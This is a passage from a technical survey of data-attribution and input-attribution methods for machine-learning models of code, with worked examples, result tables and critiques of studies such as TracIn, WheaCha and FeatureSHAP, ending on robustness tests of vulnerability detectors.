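Every example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z amounts to setting ε to −1/n:

change in weights ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the effect on that one prediction:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing z would increase the error on the test case, so z was helpful, and a negative score means that z was harmful.

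An example's influence score can differ greatly from its similarity to the test example. If the training set contains an exact copy of `save_name` and the model already predicts its label with almost no error, the copy's gradient is close to zero, and so is its influence. An unusual example that the model fits badly can have much more influence. The inverse Hessian also raises the score of an example that shifts the weights in a direction that barely changes the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten sevens from ones and found that some sevens in the training set made it less likely to recognise a particular test image as a seven. Ranking the training images by similarity did not reveal this.

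### A model with one weight

The approximation's accuracy is easy to check on a model that predicts the same number θ every time, with loss ½(z − θ)² for each training value z. If the training values are 2, 4 and 9, the best θ is their mean, 5. The gradient for each example is θ − z, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the value 9 is therefore −4, and the formula predicts that removing it will shift the mean by (1/3) × (−4) = −1.33. The true shift is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

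The estimate is too small because it assumes that the mean keeps moving at its initial rate as 9 loses weight. In fact the mean moves faster as the total weight of the examples shrinks. At θ = 5, the values 2 and 4 together pull the mean down with a force of 4. The formula divides this force by 3, the curvature of all three examples, and gets 1.33. Only two examples remain after the removal, so the correct shift is 4 divided by 2, which is 2. For this model the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true shift, which is two thirds with three examples and 99.9% with a thousand.

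The estimated effect on a prediction can have a larger error. The last two columns of this table give the change in loss on a test value of 6.

| Value removed | Estimated shift of the mean | True shift | Estimated change in test loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.00 | +1.50 | −1.00 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.33 | +0.50 | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| 9 | −1.33 | −2.00 | +1.33 | +4.00 |

The formula's estimates all have the right sign, but they make 2 look three times as harmful as 4, although removing either has the same effect. Removing 2 moves the mean past the test value to 6.5, and a straight-line estimate cannot capture that overshoot.

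A larger dataset shrinks these errors, but using a neural network introduces other errors. The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that there is only one minimum. Neither is usually true of a network. The Hessian of a model with 100 million weights also has 10¹⁶ entries, so Koh and Liang avoid writing it out. They instead approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient iteratively, then combine the result with the gradient of each training example. This approximation takes the most computation and is done once per test case, but the method still needs a gradient for every training example.

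They checked the estimates on images of handwritten digits. For a simple linear classifier, they retrained without each of the 500 training images with the highest estimated influence on one test image, removing one at a time. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. They repeated the test on a small neural network with 100 images and concluded that the scores were still informative. However, they retrained the network from its existing weights rather than from scratch, which keeps it near the original and makes the test easier to pass.

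### Tracing gradients through training

Pruthi and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, TracIn, in 2020. It uses the fact that training proceeds in small steps. In the simplest kind of training, a step on example z changes the weights by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, a number that sets the size of the step. The loss on a test case then changes by about −η times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over checkpoints saved during training. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, give the formula as

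TracIn(z, z_test) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(z_test, θₜ)

A positive total means steps on z tended to reduce the test loss. The method doesn't require a Hessian or require training to have reached a minimum.

TracIn also measures something different from the influence function, as the one-weight model shows. Suppose training began at θ = 0 and ended at 5, with a checkpoint at each of these points and a learning rate of 0.1. At the start, the values 2 and 6 both lie above θ, so a step towards 2 is also a step towards the test value of 6. The product of their gradients is (−2) × (−6) = 12. At the end, a step towards 2 moves θ away from 6, and the product is 3 × (−1) = −3. The total is 0.1 × (12 − 3) = 0.9, so TracIn rates 2 as helpful, whereas the influence function and retraining both show it to be harmful. They disagree because TracIn credits an example for progress that the other examples would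 have made without it.

### Finding mislabelled code

Influence scores have an obvious use in code datasets, where so many labels are wrong. A mislabelled function should teach the model something false and make its predictions on correctly labelled functions worse. Dau, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Using Data-Influence Methods to Detect Noisy Samples in Source Code Corpora*, turned this idea into a procedure:

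1. Train a model on the whole training set.
2. From separate validation data, select examples whose labels the model predicts correctly and with high confidence. These serve as a trusted set.
3. For each training example, add up its influence on all the trusted examples.
4. Remove the examples with the lowest totals and retrain.

They first tested it on POJ-104, a collection of 52,000 C programs in 104 classes, after giving a random new label to 10% of the programs in each class. They used two models: ASTNN, which works on syntax trees, and CodeBERT, a larger network pretrained on code and English text. The table shows the share of flagged programs that had a wrong label, which would be 10% if programs were flagged at random.

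| Model | Method | Lowest 1% | Lowest 5% | Lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | Influence function | 94% | 85% | 60% |
| ASTNN | TracIn | 91% | 80% | 56% |
| CodeBERT | Influence function | 64% | 32% | 15% |
| CodeBERT | TracIn | 72% | 49% | 35% |

Both methods work well on ASTNN. On CodeBERT the influence function is much weaker, and among the lowest 10% it does little better than chance. Judging by the numbers, it found practically no errors between the lowest 5% and the lowest 10%, where random selection would have found about 9%. Basu and colleagues, whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that influence estimates deteriorate as networks become more complex, which may explain the difference between the two models. If so, the results for ASTNN are weak evidence about current code models, which are far larger than CodeBERT.

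The second test used the real errors in Devign. CodeBERT's accuracy was 62.9% after training on the full dataset. Removing the lowest 1% of examples raised it to 63.3% with the influence function and 63.4% with TracIn, while removing a random 1% lowered it to 61.7%. The gain is small, and Dau and colleagues chose the 1% cut-off because it gave the best result. Removing 1% also could not have eliminated most of the errors, since roughly a quarter of the dataset may be mislabelled, judging by the labels that Risse and colleagues checked.

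Real labelling errors are probably harder to find than random ones, because a program with a random label stands out from its class, while real errors can resemble one another. For example, if a patch changes ten callers of one faulty function and the dataset builder labels them all vulnerable, the ten similar errors reinforce the same false pattern. The trusted set contains functions for which the model's prediction matches the label, but the match may come from a shortcut. If the model has learned to associate a variable named `buf` with vulnerability, the trusted set will include many vulnerable functions with that variable. A correctly labelled safe function with a `buf` variable will then look harmful, and the procedure may delete an example that could have corrected the model.

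Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier study, tried to make the scores more stable. They noticed that two correctly labelled examples from the same class almost always help each other, while the influence between examples from different classes is usually close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. Averaging over the whole trusted set therefore mixes the useful signal with noise. Instead, they compute a separate average for each class and keep the lowest. A mislabelled program does the most harm to its true class, so its lowest average should be strongly negative.

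Part of their explanation is algebraic. In a confident model, the errors on two examples from the same class produce a larger gradient product than the errors on two examples from different classes. Under their simplifying assumptions, the ratio of the first product to the second is the number of classes minus one, which is 103 for POJ-104 and 1 for a yes/no task such as vulnerability detection. In a yes/no task, any improvement therefore has to come from some other effect, such as a greater similarity between the representations of same-class examples.

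They tested the method on three English datasets and one of code, BigCloneBench, in which CodeBERT decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing. They changed the labels of a random share of the pairs and used 50 clean examples per class as the trusted set. The class-based scores found errors more accurately and varied less between runs on all four datasets. One variant, which uses only the angle between two gradients, did not improve. It ignores the gradients' length, which is informative because mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients.

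Both studies cover only classification and labelling tasks. A generative model outputs each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so it has no short list of classes with a few dozen trusted examples each. Dau and colleagues mention code summarisation as a future application, because programmers' comments often don't describe the code beside them, but they did not test it.

### Do the scores identify the right examples?

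For generators, the most informative test was done on natural language. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. In each pair, one model was trained on the full corpus and the other on a version without sentences that had a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself"). They kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Apart from chance effects, the removed sentences must have caused these differences. They then checked whether influence scores for the full model pointed to the removed sentences. An equivalent test for code would remove all functions that call `strcpy` from the training data and check whether the full model's influence scores for a generated `strcpy` line point to those functions.

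They compared three approximations. GradSim ignores the Hessian, while TrackStar and K-FAC estimate it in simplified forms. To isolate the property, they ranked training sentences by the difference between each sentence's influence on a correct test sentence and its influence on an incorrect version of that test sentence. They also included BM25, a standard search method that uses no model and ranks texts by the words they share with a query.

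Of the ten highest-ranked sentences, the share with the removed property reached 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", 51% for word order in certain questions and for words such as "anymore" that need a negative context, and 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, it was at most 35%. BM25 had a perfect score on reflexive pronouns, better than every influence method, and matched the best of them on questions. It did worse in the other cases, although on facts this was partly because comparing correct and incorrect sentences puts it at a disadvantage.

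Sindlinger and colleagues judged most of the other highly ranked sentences indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The experiment offers limited support for this judgment, because the filtered grammar models had also learned from the indirect sentences and still failed on the test cases, so those sentences were not enough on their own. For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved and 19% mentioned both. Very short fragments also ranked too high, probably because the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length. They trained only one model per setting, so they could not measure how much the rankings depend on chance.

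The problem may come partly from scoring each example's influence on the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Kowal and colleagues in which scoring influence on an internal concept instead led more directly to the relevant examples.

### Errors in methods that follow the training run

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied methods that, like TracIn, follow a model through its training. They compared the methods' estimates with a direct measurement, which they made by repeating the training run with one example left out of one step. The methods assume the simple steps described above, known as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but most current models are trained with AdamW, which also uses earlier gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. The researchers derived a version of the formula for AdamW and measured how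 well each version ranked the examples, using a correlation where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digit images | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network, digit images | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
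| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the formula to the training method roughly doubled the correlation for the language models. The estimates were still poor at high learning rates, because a linear estimate of each training step is less accurate for longer steps. Errors also accumulate, so the estimates were better for examples used near the end of training. The method is therefore better suited to studying a short fine-tuning run than a model's whole training.

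The baseline in this study is more thorough than TracIn because it also tracks how later steps alter the effect of an earlier one. The result is therefore relevant to the code experiments too. Nguyen and colleagues trained their models with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00005, so their TracIn scores had the same mismatch between formula and optimizer. At that learning rate, the study's SGD formula had a correlation of 0.43 for GPT-2, compared with 0.83 for the AdamW formula.

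### Disagreement between methods

Methods that measure the same thing should agree in how they rank the training data. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods based on gradients, internal representations, general-purpose text embeddings or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets. One dataset consists of coding problems, and no other 2026 comparison discussed here has a dataset devoted to code.

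Methods of different kinds agreed little on all the datasets, and gradient-based rankings had almost no correlation with embedding-based ones. When different methods did pick the same neighbours for an example in the coding and mathematics data, those neighbours tended to share a structure, such as the way a solution breaks the problem into steps. BM25 often matched prompts written from the same template. If a template asks the model to answer as a certain kind of person, for instance, its prompts share many words even when the programming tasks are unrelated.

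Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Gradient methods with and without the Hessian predicted each other fairly well, although their overall rankings hardly correlated. Schoenegger and Roth infer that one method might still stand in for the other. However, they fitted a separate predictor for each test case, and a predictor can learn that one ranking is the reverse of the other. The rankings may therefore agree for some test cases and be reversed for others, which would bring the average correlation close to zero. A user who did not know which applied to a given test case could not substitute one method for the other.

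The study did not retrain any models without the highly ranked documents, so it cannot show which methods are right. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) did run this check, on a small scale and with literary text. Its method, DABGO, trains one copy of the model to make a generated passage more likely and another to make it less likely, then looks for the training examples whose loss differs most between the two copies. For four generated sentences, the researchers removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages and trained a new model from scratch. Removing DABGO's top-ranked passages consistently led to a higher loss on the sentences than removing those ranked highest by BM25, TrackStar or a method based on embeddings.

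They also ran a quicker test on models trained on Wikipedia. They trained the model for one step on the top-ranked passages and measured the change in the output's probability. With ten passages, the relative change was 78% for DABGO, 57% for BM25 and 9% for TrackStar, the same as for random passages. With only the top passage, BM25 produced the largest change. Word matching, the method BM25 uses, is thus a serious competitor for factual text, as it was in the experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues. It could also do well on code, because library calls and identifiers are distinctive words, but none of these results establishes that.

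Of these studies, the one by Dau and colleagues comes closest to checking scores for code by retraining. It removed 1% of Devign and showed that a group of low-scoring functions did some harm, but not that any one function's score was correct.

### Scores for models that outsiders cannot open

Someone with the training data but not the model's weights can train a substitute model and compute influence scores on that. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found that this works reasonably well if the substitute's architecture is from the same family as the original's, even if their sizes differ. It failed with a randomly chosen architecture, and training the substitute to imitate the original's outputs did not fix this.

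They also found that scores computed on untrained networks were still informative. This helps with cleaning a dataset before training, but it makes the scores harder to use as explanations. An untrained network contains no information about what another network learned, so the scores must partly reflect how similar the examples are when processed by the architecture. Someone who wants to know why a particular classifier flagged `save_name` should therefore check whether an untrained copy of the network gives the same ranking.

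### From a ranking to a reason

Given these weaknesses, tools that need less compute may be better for choosing or cleaning data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, accept that simple classifiers may work as well, and argue that attribution's "distinctive utility is explanation". A ranking of documents applies to the training run it was computed for, but if researchers can work out what the influential documents have in common, they can use that property as a rule for choosing other data, and others can test the rule.

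A 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues examined toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic outputs reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Some of the high-scoring documents contained toxic passages, but others scored high because of common function words or a single unusual token in harmless text. After separating these causes, Coalson and colleagues penalised only the 2% of tokens in toxic passages during training. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level, with little loss of fluency.

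The same approach would suit vulnerability data. Suppose the 1% of Devign functions with the lowest scores turned out to be mostly callers that a patch had changed only to pass a new argument. A rule against labelling such callers vulnerable would then be more useful than the list of functions, and dataset builders could test the rule on another dataset without computing any influence scores.

Matlin and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They caution that an influence score may identify data that contributed to a behaviour, but the common feature a person sees in that data is only a hypothesis. Even if changing the data according to that hypothesis improves the model, the improvement may have another cause. They say they would be proved wrong, and attribution would not be worth the computation, if the rules it yields fail to beat simpler selection methods on new data when both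 use the same total amount of computation.

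## Finding the parts of the input that drive a prediction

Input attribution requires only the trained model and the input, whereas computing influence scores requires the training data. LIME, SHAP and plain deletion only need to query the model with altered inputs. Integrated gradients and attention-based methods need access to the model's weights.

### Deleting tokens and dividing the score

Suppose a classifier gives `save_name` a score of 0.9 for being vulnerable, and only two tokens matter, `strcpy` (A) and `buf` (B). The score is 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.1 with neither. The simplest method deletes one token at a time from the full function. Deleting A lowers the score by 0.6 and deleting B lowers it by 0.4. These add up to 1.0, but deleting both tokens lowers the score by only 0.8. The sum is too high because 0.2 of the score depends on both tokens being present, so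 deleting either one removes it and it is counted twice.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, avoids the double counting. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. One adds the tokens in every possible order, notes how much the score rises when token i arrives, and averages these gains:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

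Here n is the number of tokens, S runs over every set of tokens that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the tokens in S are present. The first bracket is the share of token orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B first, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
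| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

So A receives 0.5 and B 0.3, which add up to exactly 0.8.

LIME, published by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, creates random variants of the input with some tokens removed, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of the tokens present. The weights are the explanation. If every variant counts equally, fitting the four scores above also gives A 0.5 and B 0.3. But LIME normally gives more importance to variants close to the original. If a variant's importance halves with each missing token, A gets about 0.53 and B 0.33. The user chooses how quickly importance falls, and nothing in the classifier determines the right choice.

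Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of tokens, and a 200-token function has 2²⁰⁰ subsets, so SHAP tools score only a sample of them. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026) estimate that one common version needs about 2p + 2,048 queries for an input of p tokens, or 3,048 for 500 tokens. This quickly becomes impractical when explaining every token of a generator's output.

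Deletion can also leave code that a programmer would rarely write. Without `strcpy`, the third line of `save_name` becomes `(buf, name);`. The network has had little training on such code, so the score may fall because the code is unusual, not because `strcpy` is missing.

### Gradients and attention weights

A researcher who has the model's weights can use gradients instead of deletions. Gradients measure how quickly the score changes as the numbers that represent each token change. They can mislead when the score has levelled off. If the score reaches its maximum when `strcpy` is only half present, the gradient at the full input is zero, even though the token caused the entire increase.

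Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan and colleagues from 2017, adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the two-token example, let a and b measure how far each token is present, from 0 to 1. The formula 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2ab gives all four scores. At the full input, the gradients are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, matching the results of deletion. Along the path, where a = b = α, the gradient for A is 0.4 + 0.2α, which averages 0.5, and the gradient for B is 0.2 + 0.2α, which averages 0.3. Integrated gradients agrees with the Shapley values here because the formula is simple. With a real network the two can differ, and the result depends on the baseline. A common choice sets all the numbers for a token to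 zero, which corresponds to no token.

Attention weights take even less work, because the network computes them anyway. A large weight shows that a layer mixed a lot of information from one token into another, but not what later layers did with that information. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which different attention weights led to the same prediction, which casts doubt on reading the weights as reasons for the prediction.

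### Reducing a program and editing it

All of these methods rank tokens without setting a cutoff between important and unimportant ones. Methods designed for programs make this division more definite. SIVAND (Rabin et al., 2021) uses delta debugging, a technique for cutting a failing test input down to the part that causes the failure. It removes chunks of the program, queries the model, and keeps each removal that leaves the prediction unchanged. For `save_name`, it might leave only `strcpy(buf`, which would mean that this fragment is enough for the model to flag the code.

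Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) argue in *WheaCha* that part of an input can be enough to produce a prediction without being the reason the model made it. In one example, a model called seq-GNN correctly predicts the name `addItem` for a method that adds an item to a list. The model also predicts `addItem` from just the statement that logs the message "Add item", yet deleting that statement from the full method barely changes the model's probabilities. In their larger tests, deleting the fragments that SIVAND found almost never changed a prediction.

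A counterfactual edit is a small change to the input that makes the model give a different answer. Cito and colleagues require that the edit change both the model's prediction and the correct answer, and that the edited code look natural. To keep the code natural, they use a masked language model, a network that fills in blanks in code. The search blanks out one token and tries the network's suggested replacements. If none of them changes the prediction, the search changes another token in the most promising candidates. When it replaces an identifier, it replaces every occurrence.

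The second condition separates an explanation from an adversarial example, an edit that fools the model although the correct answer stays the same. If replacing `strcpy` with `compare` removed the flag from `save_name`, the edit would point to the copying as the reason for the flag. But if renaming `buf` to `out` were enough to remove it, the edit would reveal a weakness in the model, because the code would be as unsafe as before. The search cannot distinguish these cases because it has no correct answer to check against. Cito and colleagues treat an edit that makes no sense to a programmer as a hint that the original prediction was wrong. The new token may also push the model towards "safe" by itself, even if the old token mattered little.

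They compared the method with SEDC, which deletes tokens until the prediction changes, on a Facebook model that looks for unsafe data flows in code changes. For 10 of 11 code changes, the tokens in at least one of the top five counterfactual edits overlapped by at least half with the reasons experts had given. When they compared the methods on both overlap and explanation length, the edits won or tied in 10 cases and SEDC in 2. But the team started with a sample of 30 and dropped the changes for which its own method found no edit of five tokens or fewer. SEDC found no explanation for four of the remaining 11. Agreement with experts also measures an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model.

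Two hypothetical detectors show how these methods differ. One flags only functions that contain both `strcpy` and `buf`, and the other flags functions that contain either.

| Method | Flag needs both tokens | Either token is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one token at a time | Both look decisive | Neither seems to matter |
| Shapley values | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Smallest fragment that keeps the flag | Both tokens | One of the two |
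| Smallest edit that removes the flag | One of the two | Both tokens |

The log message in the `addItem` example may be of the second kind. The statement that adds the item is also enough for the prediction, so deleting the message changes little. That doesn't prove the model ignores the message.

### WheaCha's defining features

Wang and colleagues combine both requirements. They call the smallest set of tokens that meets them the "wheat" and the rest of the program the "chaff". The model must make the same prediction for the wheat alone and a different one for the program without it. In the `addItem` example, the wheat is `mItems.add()`. For both of the imaginary detectors, it would be `strcpy` and `buf`. The definition therefore includes tokens that can substitute for each other, but it can't distinguish a detector that requires both tokens from one that requires only one of them.

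Delta debugging struggles to find such sets because models are not consistent under deletion. In the example, it stopped at a fragment that contained `size()`, `return` and `mItems.add(position)`. Deleting any one superfluous piece changed the prediction, although deleting all of them would have restored it. HuoYan, the tool that implements WheaCha, instead tests every single statement, then every pair, and so on until it finds a combination that meets both conditions. It then deletes tokens from that combination or replaces them with a word the model has never encountered. Across more than a million programs, it never needed more than three statements and averaged less than 20 seconds per program.

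The team applied HuoYan to four models published between 2018 and 2020. The table shows the wheat's average size and contents. "Names only" means every statement in it was a single identifier, and "syntax" means at least one was a larger expression. "Data flow" means the prediction also depended on links such as the one between a variable and the place where it was last assigned. Only seq-GNN and GGNN take such links as input.

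| Model | Task | Tokens | Names only | Syntax | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Name a method | 8.5–9.9 | 50–59% | 41–50% | – |
| seq-GNN | Name a method | 5.7–6.8 | 64–78% | 22–33% | 1–3% |
| GGNN | Find a misused variable | 6.8 | 53% | 46% | 0.5% |
| CodeBERT | Describe a method | 6.8 | 49% | 51% | – |

Most predictions depended on a few names or simple expressions. For one sorting method, the variable name `swapped` was enough. Wang and colleagues say that names dominate in all four models, but in CodeBERT larger expressions are slightly ahead. For a model that names methods, relying on names is not necessarily a fault, because a call to `add` is a good reason to suggest `addItem`. The GGNN result is more troubling, because whether a variable is the wrong one often depends on how values move through the code, yet this information was essential in only one of 200 predictions.

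Fragments are as unnatural as code with deletions, so the wheat might reflect how the models react to strange input. To test this, Wang and colleagues added hundreds of thousands of fragments to the training data, with labels checked by students and hired programmers, and retrained the models. The wheat stayed the same after retraining for 93% to 97% of programs, compared with only 38% to 46% for SIVAND's fragments. The team takes this as evidence that SIVAND is unreliable, but several fragments of a program may each be enough for the prediction. SIVAND could then return a different one after retraining even if the model had hardly changed.

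They next tested whether other methods find the wheat. For each method, they took the highest-ranked share of a program's features and counted the programs where this share contained all of the wheat. The ranges cover the four models.

| Method | Top 10% of features | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2–8% | 9–14% | 23–30% |
| SHAP | 4–6% | 6–16% | 55–74% |
| Attention weights | 38–53% | 51–63% | 60–69% |

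If the wheat has eight or nine tokens, a random half of the features will contain all of it less than 1% of the time, and a random 90% will do so about 40% of the time. Integrated gradients therefore did worse than chance in the last column, which suggests that it often ranked part of the wheat at the very bottom. Attention did best in the first two columns, despite the doubts about it. These figures are less reliable than they appear, because two of the paper's tables cover the same 79,208 programs but list partly different models. According to the SPLASH (2023) conference programme, the published version of the study also covered SIVAND and counterfactual edits and found that neither captures the wheat precisely.

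The comparison uses WheaCha's definition as the correct answer, although Wang and colleagues note that the other methods measure importance by different criteria. A token outside the wheat can still raise the score, and SHAP would correctly give it credit. The low percentages show that the methods disagree and that a user who reads only the top of a SHAP ranking can miss tokens whose removal would change the prediction.

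The early version of WheaCha also connects predictions to the training data. To explain why a model named a method `reverse`, HuoYan finds the wheat of that method and of every training method with the same name. It then ranks the training methods by how similar the syntax tree of their wheat is to that of the new method's wheat. For models that can compose new names, it also considers training methods whose names contain only some of the words in the prediction. Comparing only the wheat improves on an ordinary similarity search because it ignores code that didn't affect the prediction. Wang and colleagues call the result the "root cause" of the prediction. But they didn't remove the retrieved methods and retrain the model, so the evidence that these methods caused the prediction is no stronger than for matches found by any other similarity search.

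### Prompts and generated code

Generators present two further problems. Their output has no single score, and a ranking of hundreds of input tokens for every output token would be unreadable. Vitale and colleagues address both with FeatureSHAP, which divides the input into larger pieces and calculates Shapley values for these. If the input is code, a parser separates the function's first line and each top-level statement. `save_name` would have four pieces, so only 16 subsets. If the input is a written request, a language model divides it into phrases. Repeated runs gave the same division about 86% of the time on average, so the explanation of a prompt can vary a little even if the generator doesn't.

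FeatureSHAP then removes pieces of the input, has the generator answer again, and measures how similar the new answer is to the original. This similarity replaces the classifier's score. For code, FeatureSHAP uses CodeBLEU, which compares the wording, syntax and data flow of two programs. For summaries, it uses BERTScore, which compares their meaning. The generator runs at its most predictable setting, but the explanation can still only be as good as the similarity measure. If removing a piece changes `<` to `<=` in the generated code and introduces a bug, CodeBLEU can still rate the two programs as almost identical.

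To test the method, Vitale and colleagues inserted text that made no difference to the output and checked what score it received. The scores for each prompt add up to 1, and a perfect method would give the inserted text 0. In the first version of the test, the text was a nonsense sentence, such as one about zebras in caves. In the second, it was a piece of another prompt or function. The comparison includes TokenSHAP, an earlier method that removes single tokens, and GPT-5-mini, which estimated the importance of each piece from the prompt and answer alone. The table gives the range of average scores over two tasks and four models. The largest open model was Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion parameters.

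| Inserted text | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini's estimate | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense sentence | 0.01–0.05 | 0.04–0.10 | not tested | 0.16–0.19 |
| Piece of another input | 0.01–0.04 | 0.05–0.12 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.15–0.19 |

FeatureSHAP clearly beats TokenSHAP, but the design of the test favours it. The team kept only cases where the generator gave exactly the same answer with and without the inserted text. FeatureSHAP removes the whole insertion at once, which by construction had no effect in these cases. TokenSHAP removes one word at a time, which can leave a garbled sentence that does affect the output. The selection also discarded most of the prompts, because even irrelevant text usually changed the answer in some way.

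In the table, GPT-5-mini's estimates are about as good as FeatureSHAP's, although GPT-5-mini never queried the generator it was explaining. It could recognise the inserted text because that text didn't fit the rest of the prompt. A method can therefore pass this test without any information about the model's behaviour. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that low scores for irrelevant text are necessary but not sufficient. The test also doesn't check whether the pieces with high scores influenced the output.

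CodeQ, the method of Khati and colleagues, explains each generated token separately and then summarises thousands of these explanations. To find out why a model wrote a certain token, it starts with an empty context and adds the earlier token that most increases the probability of the one to be explained. It repeats this until the model would write that token anyway. If r is the set chosen so far and w the token to be explained, the next choice is

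j* = argmax_j P(w | r ∪ {j})

The resulting set is called a rationale. The rationale for `else` in one Python program contained `if`, but also `self`, `context` and a line break. Like SIVAND's fragments, a rationale is enough to produce the prediction, but the model may make the same prediction without it. The greedy search can also miss a pair of tokens that help only when both are included.

Khati and colleagues regard their rationales as faithful by design because the rationales preserve the model's prediction, but this holds only for the fine-tuned model they queried. An ordinary generator produces erratic output when most of its context is missing, so they first fine-tuned the model on inputs with random gaps. The original model may rely on other tokens. The two models in the study are also small. Codeparrot-small, with 110 million parameters, completed Python code, and BART-large, with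 400 million, wrote tests for Java methods.

CodeQ next uses a syntax tree to assign each token in a rationale to a category, such as loops or punctuation. This grouping reduced the entropy of the explanations, a measure of how unpredictable they are, by 46% to 52%. The researchers present the reduction as evidence that the categories capture real patterns in the model's reasoning. But merging items into groups can never increase entropy, and even random groups would usually lower it substantially.

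Their main finding is that codeparrot-small relies more on surface syntax than on program logic. When the prompt was the first part of a function, its rationales contained about 117,000 tokens from the category "expression" and 69,000 from "structural", but only 328 from conditionals and 261 from loops. These counts aren't adjusted for how often each category occurs in the prompts, and most functions contain far more expressions than loops. In the same table, the median probability is higher for loop tokens (0.09) than for expressions (0.06). So the model may use loops rarely because it rarely encounters them. The result fits WheaCha's view that models respond to simple features, but it adds little independent support.

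### Whether detectors respond to the flaw

Detection Alignment, a measure from 2025, checks whether a vulnerability detector relies on the vulnerable code by comparing the lines that influenced its decision with the lines known to be vulnerable. For `save_name`, alignment would be good if the most influential lines were the declaration of `buf` and the call to `strcpy`, and poor if they were the first line and the call to `write_log`. Good alignment is not conclusive, because a detector that reacts only to the word `strcpy` will also pick out the right line.

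Das and colleagues used no explainer in the experiment described earlier, in which five detectors usually still flagged a program after an edit had removed its flaw. Their tool, VIPer, turns each program into a graph that combines its syntax tree with the flow of data and control, then uses explicit rules to look for ten kinds of flaw. One rule finds places where a program writes n bytes into a buffer with room for fewer. If `save_name` copied a fixed 40 bytes into the 24-byte `buf`, VIPer could preserve the flaw by changing 24 to 23 or 40 to 41, and remove it by changing 24 to 40 or 40 to 24. Each edit changes only one number, so a detector can give the right answers only if it compares the two sizes.

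For this kind of flaw, four of the five detectors never withdrew a flag when the sizes matched. The fifth, DeepWukong, withdrew its flag in 32% of cases. LineVul never changed its prediction after an edit to a flaw of any kind, whether or not the edit removed the flaw.

Edits to irrelevant features had large effects. When VIPer replaced identifiers with neutral names, LineVul's precision fell by 68% while its recall stayed the same, so it must have raised many more false alarms. When VIPer added the line `if(0==1) return;`, which never does anything, recall fell by 29% for DeepWukong and 21% for ReVeal, two detectors that work on graphs of the code. The detectors had learned from SARD, a large collection of test programs, and 326 of its files contain a repair with a similar condition that can never be true. Das and colleagues think the detectors may have come to associate such conditions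 with safe code. DeepDFA, which uses only the flow of data, was almost unaffected.

These results come from older detectors and a dataset with many artificial programs whose flaws follow regular patterns. The method also applies to newer models, since it only requires editing the code and querying the detector.

### Telling a bad detector from a bad explainer

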